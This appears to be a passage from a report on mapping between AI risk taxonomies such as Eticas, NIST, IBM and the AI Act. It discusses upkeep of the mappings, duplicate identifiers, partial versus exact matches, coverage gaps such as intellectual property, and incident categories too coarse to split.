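Mappings need constant upkeep because any linked taxonomy can change. Eticas had links to 14 frameworks in version 1.4.0 and 18 in version 3.0.0. Galdon Clavell and colleagues review the links by hand and are considering automating part of the work. Mistakes are easy to make at this scale. In version 1.4.0, NIST's "Data Privacy" and "Information Security" each have two identifiers. A program would treat these two categories as four, and a search for one identifier would miss the links attached to the other.

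Mappers' judgements also depend on what the mapping is for. Hernandez and colleagues, who link the AI Act to international standards, treat a match as partial if the law requires something that the standard only recommends. This is right for a company checking whether following the standard will satisfy the law, but someone looking for every document on the same subject could reasonably call the match exact. An SSSOM comment can explain the choice, but a program that reads only the relation will miss the comment.

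Sometimes a category in one taxonomy has no match in the other. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with NIST's twelve risks, they found that it covered seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. They prefer "named gaps over weak matches", so they tell users to consult another framework on copyright and patents. If they had listed a weak match instead, an auditor might have assumed that somebody had tested for intellectual property risks.

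No mapping can recover a distinction that people never recorded. Suppose a company has filed 60 incidents under IBM's "toxic output", and NIST wants to know how many were hateful and how many were obscene. The mapping links IBM's category to both of NIST's, so it shows where the incidents might belong but not how many belong in each. Someone would have to reread the incident reports, if the company still has them.
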